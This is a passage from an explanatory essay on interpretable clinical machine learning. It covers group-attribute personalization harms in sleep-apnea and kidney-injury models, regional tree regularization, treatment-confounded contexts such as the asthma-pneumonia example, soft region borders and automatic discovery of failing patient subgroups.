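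A 2026 study in England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found no evidence that equations with cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. Two race-free equations that used only creatinine were less accurate for Black people than for white people. The main obstacle to using cystatin C is that the tests are relatively expensive and not widely available.

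### When group membership makes predictions worse

Even if a division reflects a real difference, training a model with it may not benefit everyone. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) tested the effect of giving a model patients' group membership as an extra input. In one example, they trained two models to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Only the second model received each person's sex and age group. The last column converts the error rates into numbers of people.

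| Group | People | Error without groups | Error with groups | Change in wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −5 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +1 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −4 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −1 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +3 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −5 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −11 |

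The model improved overall, but two groups got less accurate predictions after disclosing their age and sex. The drop in accuracy amounts to only about four people. The table shows errors on the training data, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effects on test data.

The researchers then examined six clinical datasets with the same kind of model. On four of them, at least one group had a statistically significant increase in errors at a lenient 10% significance level. If they didn't correct for the number of groups, a dataset with six independent groups would have up to a 47% chance of at least one false alarm.

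An invented dataset from the paper shows how this harm can arise. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have a condition, while none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. A model without age or sex predicts "no" for everyone and makes 50 errors. The second model can add one amount for being female and another for being young, but no choice of amounts classifies all four groups correctly. It makes the fewest errors, 24, by misclassifying all the young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

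A neural network can represent the missing combination, so regional regularization doesn't have this limitation. However, its training still adds up errors over all patients, so improvements in one region can outweigh harm in another. Wu and colleagues also gave the region's number to networks trained with the global tree penalty on the four public datasets, but this improved neither performance nor simplicity. The regions were clusters computed from the same inputs, so the number added little new information. A patient's care unit might have been more informative.

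An engineer can easily check for harm by training one more model without the groups and comparing the two models' errors group by group. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend also checking whether people would get better predictions by misreporting their group. In a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, the error rate for men recorded as neither Black nor white would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race.

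The proposed fix is to give each group whichever of three models works best for it: a general model, one that uses group membership, or one trained only on that group. For Black men in the kidney study, a separate model reduced the error by 15.6 points. However, the test set contained only about 400 patients from six groups. The gains will also look too large if the researchers chose the models using the same patients they used to measure the gains.

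On another dataset, which divided patients by age and HIV status, separate models lowered the overall error by 0.4 points but raised it by 23.3 points in the worst-affected group. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that no single technique avoids harm on every dataset.

### Regions defined by the treatment

The intensive-care specialist who reviewed the regional trees suggested new regions based on severity and ventilation status. Doctors distinguish patients who are on a ventilator from those who aren't, but ventilation was one of the treatments the network had to predict.

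If the regions use the patient's current status, the trees for ventilation become trivial. One predicts "yes" for everyone in the ventilated region, and the other predicts "no" for everyone else. Both trees have an APL of 0, and a network that makes the same predictions is always right. The result is perfect by the usual measures, but the doctor learns nothing about why patients need ventilators.

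Using the previous hour's status avoids the circularity but doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose 97% of patients have the same status from one hour to the next. Trees that always predict no change would be right 97% of the time but miss every patient who is about to need a ventilator. To explain the decision to start ventilation, an engineer could restrict the data to patients who aren't yet on a ventilator. The specialist's regions would still make sense for predicting sedation, because a doctor deciding on sedation knows whether the patient is on a ventilator.

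The severity bands have a milder version of the same problem, because the SOFA score depends partly on two of the treatments the network predicts. The score gives points for drugs that raise blood pressure, and a patient can reach its two highest breathing scores only with breathing support.

Treatment can also distort the rule a model learns within a context. In the best-known example, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, models learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because hospitals had recognised them as high-risk and given them intensive care.

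Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, while 10% of other patients would die under ordinary care. If everyone with asthma gets intensive care and the others get ordinary care, the recorded death rates are 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. A network could learn these rates correctly, and a decision tree for the asthma patients could faithfully describe the network's predictions as "low risk". If a hospital used the tree to decide whom to send home, it would send home the patients with asthma, who are more likely than the others to die there.

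No choice of regions can fix this, because the records contain no asthma patients who received ordinary care. Naming the context can still help, since a doctor who reads "asthma: low risk" will probably notice that something is wrong. The error would be harder to notice if the context were called "cluster 4".

### How combinations multiply

People often want to combine contexts, and each new distinction multiplies the number of regions. Three severity bands and five care units give 15 regions, so predicting four treatments takes 60 trees. Also dividing patients by ventilation status would double this to 120. With that many trees, it is hard to defend the premise that people can use several short explanations, at least when they have to check the whole model.

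Each region also contains fewer patients. Wu and colleagues trained their earlier sepsis models on 7,070 patients. Fifteen regions would average 471 patients each, but their sizes would be far from equal. If a care unit has 10% of the patients and 16% of those fall in the highest severity band, the region for that unit and band has about 113 patients. If 5% of these need dialysis, the tree for dialysis would describe a rule based on about six positive cases.

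Small regions are also hard to check. If a tree agrees with the network on 27 of 30 test patients, its measured fidelity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%. Suriyakumar and colleagues derive a similar limit for separate models. In their formula, the number of people a group needs grows roughly with 1/(gain)², so guaranteeing half the gain takes about four times as many people.

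Sharing parameters is the best way to deal with the shortage of data. In regional regularization, one network learns from every patient, and what it learns about oxygen on one ward can improve its predictions on another. Because the trees describe the network's predictions instead of real outcomes, an engineer could also invent extra patients for a small region and record what the network predicts for them. But some of these patients might be medically impossible, and the tree would then use some of its tests on cases that never occur.

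Wu and colleagues offer limited evidence for sharing, based on one HIV specialist's opinion of two trees for a high-risk region. One tree came from the regularized network, and the other was trained only on that region's patients. He preferred the first because its tests captured more genetic information about the virus, which helped him reason about drug resistance. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of trees, however. To do that, the engineer has to merge combinations that don't need separate rules, as MUSE does when it describes a finished model.

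### Borders between similar patients

A region needs a border, but many medical measurements change gradually. One border in the HIV experiments was 200 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre. Patients with 199 and 201 cells may be equally ill, yet a doctor would read a different tree for each.

Chance variation in a patient's count can decide which tree applies. If a patient's repeated counts average 210 cells with a standard deviation of 30, about 37% of them will fall below 200.

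A shared network can give the two patients almost the same prediction, so that only the explanation changes abruptly at the border. If each region has its own model, the prediction can jump as well. For example, if the model below 200 cells predicts a 30% risk for these patients and the model above it predicts 10%, a difference of two cells changes the predicted risk by 20 percentage points.

A soft border would remove most of the jump. The weight of the upper model could rise steadily from 0 at 180 cells to 1 at 220:

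weight of the upper model = (count − 180) / 40

At 199 cells the weight is 0.475, and the combined risk is 0.525 × 30% + 0.475 × 10% = 20.5%. At 201 cells it is 19.5%, so the difference between the two counts shrinks from 20 percentage points to one. But a reader with a patient near the border has to work through two models and average them.

The regions could also overlap, so that patients with 180 to 220 cells belong to both. The network would then have to follow a simple rule on both sides of the border, and any patient for whom the two trees disagree would be easy to find. Wu and colleagues' method allows this, but none of the regions in their experiments on real data overlapped. They also averaged their results over whole regions, which could hide problems among patients near a border.

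### Contexts that change or divide specialists

A context can keep its name while its meaning changes. The World Health Organization advised doctors in 2010 to start HIV treatment at 350 CD4 cells or fewer. It raised the limit to 500 in 2013, and in 2015 it recommended treatment for everyone with HIV. The usual advice for a patient with 400 cells changed in 2013 from waiting to starting treatment. A network trained on records from before 2013 might have a simple rule for such patients that no longer describes what happens to them.

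New treatments can also create contexts that nobody has listed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a new treatment may leave visible traces on medical images, which could make existing categories obsolete at any time. An engineer who measured fidelity and accuracy in each region every few months would catch a rule that had stopped working, but only if the hospital recorded the outcomes and the region had enough patients.

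Specialists can disagree about contexts even when they have the same evidence. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that a joint task force of two American kidney organisations worked for ten months before recommending that all laboratories in the United States adopt the 2021 equation immediately. According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation but did not report separate values for Black people. The same blood sample from the invented 60-year-old man therefore gives an estimate of 63 under the American recommendation and 59 under the European one, which puts him on different sides of the threshold for kidney disease.

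Doctors at one hospital might draw a model's regions differently from other doctors. A researcher could test whether this matters by asking several specialists to divide the same patients independently, training a network with each division, and comparing the predictions. Large differences would mean that the model depends on which specialists the engineer asked. If the predictions were similar, that would be reassuring, but it would also suggest that the specialists' beliefs had little influence on training.

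### Finding and revising contexts

Because people can't list every important group in advance, researchers also search for groups automatically. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to cluster the network's internal representations of test images showing one condition. They tried two to five clusters and looked for pairs with very different error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would have a good chance of noticing and naming the difference.

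The same search failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The network had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The disease appeared in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference a radiologist could easily overlook.

Recent work on medical images explains why both people and clustering can miss groups where a model fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that these groups don't always match the information that developers have recorded about patients. Clustering doesn't need those records, but it relies on a network's internal representations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as how a machine took the image. If those differences cause errors, the representations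 may not contain enough information to reveal them.

Once someone has named a failing group, an engineer can account for it in training. *Beyond Metadata* identifies GroupDRO as the standard method for known groups. GroupDRO trains the model to reduce error in the group where it is highest, much as the regional tree penalty targets the region with the highest APL. An engineer could use both, so that the model could not become simple for a ward with 5% of the patients by making useless predictions there.

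An automatic search can also find groups that look worse only by chance. If an engineer tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% significance level, and the model works equally well for all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to fail. The engineer needs a second set of patients to confirm the result, and should also test the group's name on other specialists, as with any named cluster.

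Nobody has yet shown that alternating between training a network and asking specialists to revise its regions improves regional regularization. Wu and colleagues leave this to future work. Their reviewer's suggestion about ventilation status would make a good first test. The researchers could accept it for sedation, reject it for ventilation, retrain the network, and check on new patients whether the sedation trees had become shorter or more accurate.
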